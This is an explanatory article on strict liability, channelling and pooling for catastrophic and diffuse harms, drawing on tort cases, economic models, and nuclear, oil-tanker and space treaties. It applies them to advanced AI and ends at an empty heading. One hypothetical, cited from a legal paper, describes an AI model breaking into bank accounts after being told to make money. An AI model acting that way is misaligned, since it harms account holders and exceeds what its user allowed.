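# Strict liability, risk pooling and liability channelling for catastrophic and diffuse technology risks

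## Why ordinary fault liability struggles with very large and very scattered harms

Strict liability, risk pooling and liability channelling are changes lawmakers make to ordinary accident law when a technology could cause losses too large for any firm to pay, or so thinly spread that nobody sues. Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Channelling directs the claims for a kind of accident to one named party. Pooling shares the loss among several firms or insurers, sometimes with state backing. Legislatures have used these tools in different combinations for nuclear power, oil tankers, hazardous waste and vaccines, and legal scholars now argue over their use for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All three depart from negligence, the default rule for accidents in common-law countries.

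### What tort law is for

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which a court will grant a remedy, usually money (called damages). The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct, and punishing wrongdoers. Punishment plays a small part in most accident cases, and anyone designing a liability regime will care more about a fourth function, spreading losses. A drug company that must pay for injuries can insure against them and add the premium to its prices, so that a million buyers each bear a few cents of a loss that would have ruined any one of them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, therefore treats the liability system as an implicit insurer of victims, and counts against it the expense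 of lawyers and courts and the time litigants spend.

Liability deters through the damages a company expects to pay. Suppose a safety valve cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 3% to 1%, which reduces losses by an average of $20,000 a year. A company that would have to pay for the accident has reason to buy the valve if it costs less than $20,000 a year. If the company would never have to pay, it has no such reason, because the savings go to other people.

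### What a claimant must prove

Under negligence law, a victim recovers only by proving that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers usually divide the claim into duty, breach, causation and damage, though according to the UBC Wiki, Canadian courts have counted anywhere from two to five elements.

A driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone has breached the duty of reasonable care that motorists owe to other people on the road. The pedestrian must then show that the injury would not have happened but for the lapse. The injury must also be a direct and foreseeable enough result of the lapse for a court to hold the driver liable, a requirement known as proximate cause. Finally, the damage must be of a kind that courts compensate. A broken leg or a wrecked bicycle qualifies, but lost revenue that does not result from physical injury often does not, since courts are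 reluctant to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss. A claimant who fails to establish any one of these elements loses the case.

### Where the claim breaks down

In a simple model, negligence liability leads a firm to take the socially optimal level of care under ideal conditions. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. The expected total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, which is lowest at some level of care *x\**. If courts set the standard of reasonable care at *x\**, a firm that spends *x\** owes nothing if an accident happens, while a firm that spends less owes *h* for each accident. The firm therefore minimizes its own expected costs by spending exactly *x\**.

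That result, which Shavell sets out, holds only if the court can work out *x\**, observe what the firm did, and tell which harms the firm caused. The firm must also have enough money to pay *h*, and the victims must sue. Very large harms and very scattered harms break different conditions on this list.

Fault liability is hard to apply to a new technology because the standard of care is unclear. In an established trade, a court can look to custom, safety statutes and industry standards, and it can overrule custom that is lax. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. A court can make that comparison only if someone knows what the precaution costs and what it prevents. *Tort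 Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that breaks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. If nobody can reliably predict such behaviour, it is hard for a court to decide how much testing the developer should have done.

Scholars disagree about how much this weakens a claim. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that negligence cannot address behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no court can identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing the system at all, given that risk, can be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court reasoned similarly in 2014 when it held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug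 that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The comparison is weaker where a developer had no means of discovering the danger, because the drug company's breach depends on what it knew or should have known.

Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by pleading that its model's dangerous behaviour was unpredictable; each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Disproving that claim is expensive and requires expert witnesses, and many qualified experts have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but letting the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself when a model plainly malfunctions. On this evidence, proving breach for a new technology is expensive and uncertain. This is a less serious objection than Weil's, but the difficulty is still enough to deter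 some victims from suing and reduce the settlements others receive.

A victim who proves their whole case may still find that the defendant cannot pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A few of the largest technology companies might survive a $125 billion liability, but if an AI system helped someone release a virus as costly as Covid-19, the developer's entire assets would cover only a small fraction of the loss.

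Victims may also be unable to prove who caused their harm. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, let alone whose system it was. Even a victim who knows whom to suspect may be unable to show that the suspect probably caused the harm. Suppose ten people a year in a district develop a certain cancer from other causes, and a factory's emissions cause four more cases. Each of the fourteen patients can show only a 4 in 14 chance, about 29%, that the factory caused their cancer, and a civil court ordinarily requires more than 50%. All fourteen therefore lose, and the factory pays nothing for the four cancers it caused.

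Deliberate misuse also makes fault claims harder to win. Courts tend not to hold a defendant liable when a third party misused its product in a way the defendant could not have foreseen, and some have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable.

Victims may also have a strong case but lose too little to justify suing. If a faulty billing program overcharges two million customers by $15 each, its operator has taken $30 million, but no customer will hire a lawyer to recover $15. Class actions, in which a single suit covers many victims, lower the cost per victim. However, Shavell expects them to cost more than the alternatives when pollution continuously affects millions of people and a court must measure each victim's damage. Unless courts multiply the damages by ten in the case it loses, a firm that has to pay for only one in ten of the harms it causes bears a tenth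 of their cost and has less reason to take care.

### Catastrophic harm and diffuse harm

These failures occur in different kinds of accident. A catastrophic harm, such as the damage from a reactor meltdown, comes from one event or one connected chain of events. Many of its victims know that they have lost something and what caused it, and a family that has lost its home has every reason to sue, but the responsible party cannot pay for all the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes widen the gap between harm and compensation by limiting liability that they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate".

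Diffuse harm spreads over many victims, many causes or a long time, so individual suits are not worth bringing or nobody can prove causation. As a result, the firm responsible pays nothing, though it could often afford to compensate everyone. Some diffuse harm also falls outside the kinds of damage that tort law covers. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the examples of election interference and a polluted information environment, neither of which is easily treated as personal injury or property damage.

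When a technology is new, the standard of care can be unclear whether the harm is very large or very scattered. A single event can also cause both kinds of harm. A computer worm that escaped from a developer's test environment and damaged millions of machines might bankrupt the developer while costing each owner a few hundred dollars, with no sign of where the worm came from. The distinction is still useful because a bigger fund helps when the developer cannot pay, while easier proof of causation helps victims who cannot show who harmed them, and neither remedy solves the other problem.

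### Three design questions

Nuclear law combines strict liability, channelling and pooling, which serve different purposes. Strict liability sets the standard of liability, channelling determines who is liable, and pooling determines where the money comes from.

Under strict liability, the claimant no longer has to prove breach. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the traditional examples: a person who blasts with dynamite pays the neighbour hit by the rubble, and the owner of a pet tiger pays the person whose hand it bites off, however careful the blaster or owner was. Economists also argue for the rule because of its effect on how much of a risky activity firms choose to undertake. But the claimant still has to prove causation and damage, and the rule does not give the defendant any more money to pay damages.

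The ordinary rule lets a victim sue everyone who contributed to the harm, often under joint and several liability, where any responsible party can be made to pay the whole loss and must then seek shares from the others. If three firms are equally to blame for a $90 million loss and one is bankrupt, the victims can collect all $90 million from the two solvent firms. They would get only $60 million if each firm owed just its own share. Joint and several liability thus moves the risk of a co-defendant's bankruptcy from the victims to the other firms. But it also means that the richest firm attracts the lawsuit even if its part was small, every firm has to consider insuring against the entire loss, and a second round of litigation follows over the shares. Legislatures in many US states have narrowed the rule. Channelling names the payer in advance, which removes much of the argument over whom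 to sue.

Who pays also affects incentives. Shavell shows that when several firms act independently and strict liability splits the loss among them, each takes too little care, because a firm that will bear a third of the harm counts only a third of the harm its precautions would prevent. Under a well-run negligence rule, by contrast, a firm bears the whole loss if it alone fails to take due care.

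A legislature can change who pays without changing the standard of liability. For example, an employer must pay for a crash its driver causes on company business, even if the employer did nothing wrong, but the victim still has to prove that the driver was careless.

Under Friedman's pooling proposal, if one AI company caused a catastrophe that it could not fully pay for, the other leading AI companies would cover the excess, with riskier companies contributing more. The scheme would work equally well with negligence or strict liability, but Friedman concedes that it depends on one of them working. If courts rarely find anyone liable, the pool will rarely have to pay, and its members will have little reason to worry about the bill.

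So a statute can adopt one of these tools alone or any combination of them. Whether to cap liability or require insurance are separate choices. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident by reference to the insurance available to the industry, and Kierans and colleagues stress that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do. In Shavell's model, a ceiling on damages leads to too little care and too much of the risky activity, since firms expect to pay less than the harm they expect to cause. A legislature might accept these effects for other reasons, but strict liability does not require a cap. Compulsory insurance is also separable from strict liability, since motorists in many countries must carry insurance but are liable only for negligence.

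### How liability differs from regulation and from a tax on risk

Liability takes effect after harm has happened, although the prospect of paying influences behaviour beforehand. Regulators can act earlier by requiring tests, equipment or a licence, and can punish a firm that doesn't comply even if nobody has been hurt. A corrective tax charges a firm for the harm its activity is expected to cause, whether or not an accident follows.

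Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability does well where firms understand their risks better than officials do and where accidents are rare, since courts are needed only after an accident. Regulation does better where firms could not pay for the harm or would escape suit, as is typical of catastrophic and diffuse harms, but officials may know too little to write good rules. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither instrument alone reduces risk by the right amount.

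A tax works better than liability when a firm's assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If the harm occurs, the firm can pay at most a tenth of it. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $10,000, which the firm can afford. However, the state has to know the probability and size of the harm to set that tax, and for a new technology it may know neither. The tax also doesn't compensate victims, because the money goes to the treasury.

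Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from investigating its product's dangers, because the investigation creates documents that claimants can later use to show that the company knew of them. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for AI, where the companies that create the risks have most of the expertise on them. He concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate, with independent parties checking that they do.

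## Choosing strict liability over negligence

English judges held careful landowners liable for some accidents about a century before economists worked out a reason for doing so. In the leading case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had built a reservoir over a disused mine, and water leaked through the old shafts into a neighbour's working mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay.

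### From Rylands v Fletcher to the Restatements

Under the rule in *Rylands*, a person who brings onto land something likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it there "at his peril". Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. If the water in *Rylands* had collected through ordinary use of the land, the neighbour would have had no claim. Later judges, quoted in an Oxford University Press teaching guide, defined non-natural use as a special use that increases the danger to others, and excluded uses that serve the general benefit of the community. The judges of the 1860s probably had in mind the waterworks companies' reservoirs that had burst. According to *Transco v Stockport*, a later House of Lords case, Cairns had advised on compensation after one of these disasters.

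English courts have since narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water Company*, solvent from a tannery seeped into the ground and reached a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away. The trial judge thought that using solvent was a natural use of a tannery's land. The House of Lords disagreed, but the tannery still won because it could not have foreseen the contamination. According to *Estates Gazette*, Lord Goff treated *Rylands* as an extension of nuisance, the tort of interfering with a neighbour's use of land, to cover a single escape. Because the harm must be foreseeable, the English rule would do little for victims of a new technology whose dangers nobody foresaw.

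American courts adopted *Rylands* and widened its scope. Many follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law published as guidance by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The first Restatement, from 1938, quoted by an Alaskan court in a judgment published by Justia, defined an activity as "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate and was not a matter of common usage. Storing explosives met this definition.

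*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes and discusses section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977), which lists six factors for a court to weigh when deciding whether to impose strict liability. If a contractor blasts rock to make room for a basement in a city, the court considers how likely the work is to hurt someone and how bad the injury would be, since flying rock can kill. It then considers whether reasonable care would remove the risk. The contractor can limit the charge and cover the rock with heavy mats, but cannot find every crack through which the shock might travel. The court also considers whether the activity is common. Blasting is uncommon, while driving is a matter of common usage because most adults do it, even though it may injure far more people. Location matters too, since the same charge in a remote quarry endangers hardly anyone. Finally, the court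 weighs the activity's value to the community against its dangers, so it may be less willing to hold a quarry strictly liable in a town that depends on it.

Danger alone does not justify strict liability under this test. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a Washington State case about natural gas, Justice Pearson would not impose it merely because an accident was likely and would be severe. Even if care could not have removed the risk, he would have required the court to consider the activity's common usage, location and value too.

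The six factors have no fixed weights, so the outcome is hard to predict. When a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, the trial judge held the manufacturer that had shipped it strictly liable, but the appeal court reversed the ruling. Sykes attributes the disagreement to how each court interpreted the factors and applied them to the facts. Notes on jury instructions from the Illinois Courts describe another claim that failed because the plaintiff had not alleged enough facts to show that storing containers of highly flammable chemicals in the warehouse was abnormally dangerous. A legislature that wants strict liability for a particular activity can avoid this uncertainty by naming the activity in the statute.

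Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials, *Strict Liability*, set out the Third Restatement's shorter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and must not be a matter of common usage. A chemical store beside a school could meet the first condition if a leak remained a serious danger after every reasonable precaution. Location still affects the size of the risk but is no longer a separate factor. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) points out that the activity's value is no longer a direct factor either. The operator could not escape strict liability by showing that the town needs the chemicals.

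The common-usage condition is harder to defend. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts that courts should impose strict liability only on dangerous activities, but calls it a mistake to require that the activities also be uncommon. That requirement exempts a dangerous activity once enough people take it up, even though the total harm may then be larger. The objection matters for any technology that starts out rare and becomes common.

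### Care and the amount of activity

The economic case for strict liability depends on the difference between how carefully a firm carries out a risky activity and how much of it the firm does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that both rules can lead a firm to take due care, but only strict liability makes it take into account the harm from doing more of the activity.

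Suppose a company stores chlorine near a town, and each year there is a 2% chance of a leak that would do $1 billion of harm. A containment system costing $4 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million, so the system is worth buying.

Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $20 million a year without the system and $14 million with it ($4 million for the system and $10 million in damages). Under negligence, a court that knows these figures would find the company careless for not buying the system. The company again expects to pay $20 million without the system, but only $4 million with it, because a careful company owes no damages. It therefore buys the system under either rule.

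Suppose the company could add a storage tank that would earn $3 million a year after all its ordinary costs. The tank would raise the chance of the leak by half a percentage point, adding $5 million a year in expected harm, so society would lose a net $2 million a year. A strictly liable company would bear that loss itself, so it would not build the tank. A company liable only for negligence would build it and keep the $3 million, because it is taking due care and the town would bear the extra harm.

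In Shavell's notation, *x* is the level of care and *y* is the amount of activity. Let *a(x, y)* be the value of the activity to the injurer after the cost of care, and *L(x)* the expected harm from each unit of activity. The value to society is

*W = a(x, y) − yL(x)*.

A strictly liable injurer pays *yL(x)* in expected damages, so its own gain equals society's, *a(x, y) − yL(x)*, and it chooses the care and activity that are best for society. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the required standard of care *x̄* pays no damages and maximizes *a(x̄, y)* alone. It expands its activity until one more unit brings it no benefit, whereas the best level for society is where that benefit equals *L(x̄)*, the expected harm from the extra unit.

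Treating excessive activity as negligence would close this gap, but Shavell doubts that courts could do it, because a judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Courts could instead make the activity more expensive, and so discourage it, by requiring more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, but this only partly solves the problem. The same problem arises with anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care. For example, if they do not consider how much a firm spends on safety research, a firm liable only for negligence has too little reason to pay for it.

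When a firm sells what it makes, the effect works through prices. In Shavell's example, strictly liable taxi companies add the expected cost of injuring pedestrians to their fares, so people take fewer taxis. Under negligence, the fares leave that cost out. This difference between the rules depends on the victims being strangers to the firm. If they are customers who know the risk, such as diners who know how often a restaurant's food makes people ill, they treat it as part of the price and buy the right amount under either rule.

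### When the result fails

The argument is weaker if victims can also reduce the harm. Suppose a car importer could save $100,000 a year in rent by parking $30 million worth of cars beside the chlorine store. If each year there is a 1% chance of a leak that would ruin all the cars, the expected damage is $300,000 a year. A strictly liable chlorine company would have to pay for the cars, so the importer would park there to save the rent. Under negligence, the importer would bear the loss if the company had been careful, so it would look for another site.

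Strict liability often comes with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who was careless. The defence encourages victims to take care, but it gives the importer no reason to park elsewhere unless a court would consider parking there careless. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on losses and levels of care can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each side chooses the right amount of activity only if it bears the entire loss, and they cannot both bear all of it. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity is more important to control. Shavell uses this to explain why strict liability covers keeping wild animals and ultrahazardous work. In these cases the injurer is doing something unusual, while the victims are living ordinary lives that there is no reason to restrict.

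A company that cannot pay in full responds differently. Suppose the chlorine company has only $300 million to lose. Under strict liability, the containment system would save it 1% of $300 million, or $3 million a year, which is less than the $4 million cost, so it does not buy the system. Under negligence, it compares the $4 million cost with a 2% chance of losing $300 million, or $6 million, and buys the system. The extra tank adds only $1.5 million to its expected damages under strict liability, so it builds the tank. In this example, strict liability produces less care than negligence and does not restrain activity. A requirement to carry insurance can change these figures.

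Disputes over causation have a similar effect. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, reproduced in Open Casebook, homeowners claimed a contractor's blasting had damaged their property. Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, then sent the case back because the parties still disagreed about whether the blasting had caused the damage. If victims of the chlorine company could prove causation only a quarter of the time, the containment system would save the company $2.5 million in damages under strict liability, again less than its cost.

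Strict liability can also discourage an activity that society would want more of. Suppose the extra tank supplied a waterworks and its neighbours gained health benefits worth $4 million a year that the company could not charge for. With the company's $3 million profit and the $5 million of expected harm included, society's net gain would be $2 million a year. A strictly liable company would still not build the tank, because it would pay for all the harm but receive less than half of the benefit. A subsidy of more than $2 million a year would make the tank profitable and keep the company's incentive to prevent leaks, but officials would have to estimate the value of the health benefit.

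### Strict liability for defective products

American lawyers also speak of strict liability for products, but it applies only when the product is defective. A person injured by chlorine cannot recover from its manufacturer simply because chlorine is dangerous, and the manufacturer is not liable for every accident that results from selling more of it.

If a cylinder leaks because it left the factory with a cracked weld, the manufacturer is liable for this manufacturing defect however carefully it inspected its cylinders. If the cylinder is exactly as the manufacturer intended but has a valve that opens too easily, the claim concerns its design. American courts commonly compare the risks and benefits of the design with those of a safer alternative. The manufacturer will probably lose if it could have fitted a better valve for a few dollars, but may win if it could have prevented the leak only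 by making the cylinder too heavy to lift.

According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the technology newsletter Hyperdimensional, courts had applied strict liability to design defects for several decades before the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement recommended weighing a design's risks against its benefits. The essay considers this test closer to negligence. Expert witnesses must again argue over what the manufacturer should have done. A manufacturer whose design passes the test also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can leave their cost out of its prices.

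The effect of a "strict" liability law depends on what the claimant has to prove, so it is worth checking this in a draft law before relying on the word. A firm that is liable for harm from an activity has a reason to do less of it. If the firm is liable only for harm caused by defects, as under the EU's Product Liability Directive, it has a reason to remove the defects. It then has a reason to limit sales only to the extent that defects remain.

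### Evidence from state hazardous-waste laws

Few researchers have measured what happens when lawmakers replace negligence with strict liability. The best evidence comes from American states' "mini-Superfund" laws, modelled on the federal Superfund programme for cleaning up hazardous-waste sites. Federal law already imposed strict liability for the worst sites. The number of states that had adopted it for the other sites rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995.

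In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, a 1998 working paper that became a 1999 journal article, Alberini and Austin used these differences as a natural experiment. They counted the chemical spills each state reported to a federal database from 1987 to 1995, including 12,662 releases of acids and 5,995 of ammonia, and analysed those at fixed sites such as factories. They then compared states with different liability rules, allowing for the number of factories and mines, the amount of hazardous waste, population density and membership of environmental groups.

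States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than otherwise similar states with negligence, the opposite of what supporters of strict liability would expect. But the gap disappeared for chlorinated solvents once Alberini and Austin accounted for the mix of industries. When they analysed the two groups of states separately, they also found that a state with an average number of plants would have 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, a difference that was not statistically significant.

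Small plants accounted for much of the remaining difference. In states with strict liability, spills rose with the number of plants that had fewer than 20 employees, but usually had no clear relationship to the number of larger plants. This fits the example of the company with $300 million, since a small firm has less to lose. However, the relationship between plant size and spills differed significantly between the two liability rules only for acids and chlorine. For ammonia, the test statistic of 3.43 was below the researchers' threshold of 5.99. The researchers also had no data on firms' assets, and a small plant may belong to a rich company.

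A more basic problem with the comparison is that states may adopt strict liability because they have many spills. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and Austin (1997) studied how states' industries, wealth, education and politics affected when they switched to strict liability. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), they included that choice in their analysis and counted people injured in spills rather than the number of spills. They first estimated each state's probability of adopting strict liability from characteristics such as its past spills, waste sites and voting record. They then used that probability, instead of the law actually in force, to explain the injuries.

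Modelling the states' choice of law reversed the result. States with more serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, and adopting it made later spills less serious. In a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Austin and Alberini (2001) reported that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases, but again they found this only when they modelled the choice of law.

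The second set of results is more persuasive because it deals with an obvious source of error. But it depends on the strong assumption that a state's past spills affect its current injuries only through the law or other factors in the model. If some states have older equipment or weaker inspectors, those conditions could cause spills year after year and bias the estimate. A few large accidents could also strongly affect the injury figures, since the average state had about 13 injuries a year, with a standard deviation of 54.

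Alberini and Austin also looked for signs that large firms were handing dangerous work to small ones. They cite Allied Chemical, which in 1973 subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two former Allied employees. When regulators later fined that company $3.8 million for the pollution, it was worth $32. The 1999 results were consistent with widespread subcontracting of this kind. But small plants' share of all plants rose only from 67% to 70% while many states were changing their laws, and the 2001 version found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to those changes. Small firms may have taken on riskier work without becoming more numerous.

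These studies concern the cost of cleaning up ordinary industrial pollution. They give some evidence that strict liability makes firms more careful, and a reason to worry about firms with few assets. They cannot show how a firm would respond to a possible loss a thousand times larger than any spill in the data.

### The case for negligence

The best argument for negligence is that it already deters most preventable accidents without making careful firms pay. The appeal court in the Chicago tank-car case reasoned that careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so the threat of a negligence claim gave firms enough reason to be careful. It saw no need to discourage the shipment of chemicals as well. If care can remove nearly all of the risk, little harm remains for strict liability to build into prices.

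Supporters of negligence add that strict liability could stop useful work on new technologies. Hyperdimensional's essay observes that rocket launches, Covid vaccines and mobile-phone towers all developed with some protection from liability, and warns that wider liability could end the rapid growth of software. Those examples do not show that the protection caused the innovation, but the concern is reasonable where inventors create large benefits for other people, as with the waterworks. In such cases strict liability would discourage some worthwhile projects, and a legislature may not trust itself to subsidize the right ones.

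Negligence relies on a court to identify the right precautions, which strict liability does not require. A firm that must pay for the harm has reason to look for precautions that no judge or expert witness has thought of, and to avoid the activity if it finds none. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes a 1980 article by Rizzo, who prefers strict liability partly because technological change makes efficient care so hard to determine. Strict liability can also be defended as fair. Shavell cites George Fletcher's view that it belongs where one party imposes a risk on others that they do not impose in return. Two drivers endanger each other, but the people living beside a chlorine store pose no comparable risk to its owner.

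This reply is strongest for accidents where a careful firm still poses a large risk to strangers and could pay for the harm it causes. A legislature that adopts strict liability for firms with few assets needs to ensure that compensation can be paid, or those firms may take less care than before.

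## Directing all claims to one responsible party

A statute that imposes strict liability still has to specify who is liable. Hundreds of firms may help to build and run a nuclear reactor, and laws that use channelling usually name the company that operates it.

### What channelling achieves

Suppose a cooling pump fails, a reactor releases radiation and a farmer has to destroy a season's crop. Without channelling, she has to decide whether to sue the operator, the pump's manufacturer or the contractor that maintained it. Each is likely to blame the other two, and she may spend years paying experts to find out who was at fault. If the law combines channelling with strict liability, she claims against the operator and has to prove only that the accident caused her loss.

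The Vienna Convention of 1963, a treaty on nuclear liability, directs claims to the operator of the nuclear installation. Under the text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the operator is liable "upon proof that such damage has been caused by a nuclear incident" at its installation. The amended version, also from the IAEA, defines the operator as the person whom the state has designated or recognised as such. A potential claimant can therefore find out before an accident whom she would claim against.

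Channelling also makes better use of scarce insurance. Suppose insurers will risk at most $500 million on any one reactor. If the operator and 49 suppliers all need cover for the same accident, insurers might have to pay out on all fifty policies at once, so they can offer an average of only $10 million each. If the pump manufacturer is at fault, its $10 million may be the only insurance money available to victims. When only the operator can be liable, insurers can offer it the whole $500 million in cover.

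Suppliers benefit because they no longer risk their whole business on a small sale. A company that earns $200,000 from a pump has little reason to accept a possible liability of billions. According to Brown's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), uncertainty over liability slowed private firms' entry into the US nuclear industry after Congress opened it to them in 1954. Government contractors had to negotiate indemnities, or promises to cover their liability, separately at each tier of the supply chain. Brown wrote this history for a group of contractors that wanted to keep their protection, but suppliers in India later raised similar objections.

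### What it costs

A supplier that cannot be held liable has less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a pump manufacturer could spend $1 million on extra tests that would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1% over the life of a plant. The tests would reduce expected harm by $2 million, so they are worth doing. A manufacturer that had to pay for the accident would run them, but if the law directs all claims to the operator, the manufacturer saves nothing by testing.

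The operator would save $2 million, though, so it could pay for the tests or require them in the purchase contract. This works only if the operator knows which tests matter, can check that the manufacturer did them properly, and expects to bear the loss. If a cap limited its liability to $500 million, the tests would be worth only $500,000 to it, and neither company would pay for them.

A right of recourse lets a party that has paid victims recover money from others who contributed to the harm. This restores some of the supplier's incentive to take care. Victims need not wait for the recourse claim to be settled, because they have already been paid. But suppliers again need insurance and lawyers, and some may decide not to sell.

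### Legal channelling in the nuclear treaties

The strictest form, legal channelling, bars victims from suing anyone except the named party. The Vienna Convention uses it, as does the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe. If the farmer sues the pump manufacturer, the court has to dismiss her claim even if the manufacturer admits that the pump was defective.

Under both treaties, the operator can recover money only from a supplier that expressly agreed to this in a contract, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. A welder whose carelessness caused an accident, for example, would not have to repay the operator unless he had agreed to in a contract.

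Victims also generally have to claim in the courts of the country where the accident happened, and the revised versions of both treaties require that country to choose a single court to hear the claims. One court can treat similar claims alike and divide limited money among all the victims, and other member countries have to enforce its judgments. But victims across the border have to claim in a foreign country, whose government may own the plant.

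Japan belonged to neither treaty at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, but its own law channelled liability in much the same way. Several thousand people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because only the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, could be liable. American sailors who had helped in the relief effort sued General Electric in California, but lost in 2020 when a US appeal court applied the Japanese rule. Neither court had to decide whether the reactors' design had made the accident worse. Channelling spared the suppliers a long trial, which might have produced evidence that other reactor owners could use.

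### Economic channelling in the United States

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the farmer can still sue the pump manufacturer, but the manufacturer does not pay her with its own money. The insurance and government indemnities that the Act requires cover anyone who may be liable for the accident, up to the legal limit. This arrangement is known as economic channelling. Brown uses the insurers' term for it, "omnibus" cover.

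The US Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act* (2023), a report to Congress, explains that the Act supplements state tort law. After a small accident, the farmer might therefore have to prove negligence if her state's law requires it. If an accident causes substantial damage outside the site, the Act makes defendants give up certain defences, so liability is in effect strict. Amendments in 1988 let federal courts take over any suit arising from a nuclear incident, so that they can handle all the claims together.

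Under economic channelling, victims can still seek a finding that the manufacturer was at fault, and the evidence may help prevent another accident. The manufacturer still faces the time and publicity of a lawsuit. But while the cover lasts, it has about as little financial reason to take care as under legal channelling.

Before renewing the Act in 1988, Congress debated subrogation, which would have let the government recover from careless contractors the money it had paid to their victims. It rejected the idea and also declined to exclude gross negligence from the indemnity. Instead, as Brown recounts, it strengthened the civil and criminal penalties for the Department of Energy's contractors.

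Penalties can punish a dangerous shortcut before anyone is hurt, and they do not reduce the money available to victims. But they depend on an inspector finding the violation and can be small compared with the possible harm. Since 2005, for example, a non-profit contractor's penalties have been capped at the fees it received in the year of the violation.

The two kinds of channelling are similar enough that countries using either can join the same treaty. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which came into force in 2015, requires its members to use legal channelling. It exempts the United States from this requirement as long as American law keeps strict liability for accidents that cause substantial off-site damage, indemnifies everyone who may be liable and provides a minimum amount of cover.

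### Shipowners and launching states

Tanker law directs claims to the ship's registered owner but protects fewer of the other parties than the nuclear treaties do. The 1969 convention on oil pollution, reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, barred claims against the owner's servants and agents. It let the owner seek recourse from third parties, which the nuclear treaties mostly prevent.

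The 1992 version protects a longer list of people, including the crew, the pilot, salvage crews, the ship's manager and any charterer (a company that hires the ship). A listed person loses this protection if they caused the damage intentionally, or "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result". Anyone not on the list, such as the shipbuilder, can still face claims under national law.

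The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes launching states liable for damage caused by their space objects. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges for its launch, or provides the territory or facility. If Russia launched a satellite from Kazakhstan at the Indian government's request, all three countries would be launching states, and a victim's government could claim the whole loss from any of them. Liability is strict for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but depends on fault for damage in space. The victim's government normally makes the claim through diplomatic channels. Victims can instead sue in the launching state's courts, so the convention does not direct every claim to one place.

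Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over its northern territories in January 1978. Searching for the radioactive debris and removing it cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

Canada knew which state was responsible, but that did not settle how much the state owed, and no court could order it to pay. The convention provides for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. The two governments negotiated a settlement instead. They could also have disputed whether the clean-up counted as damage, because the convention's definition covers injury and loss of property, and most of the debris had fallen on empty land.

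### How victims get round the channel

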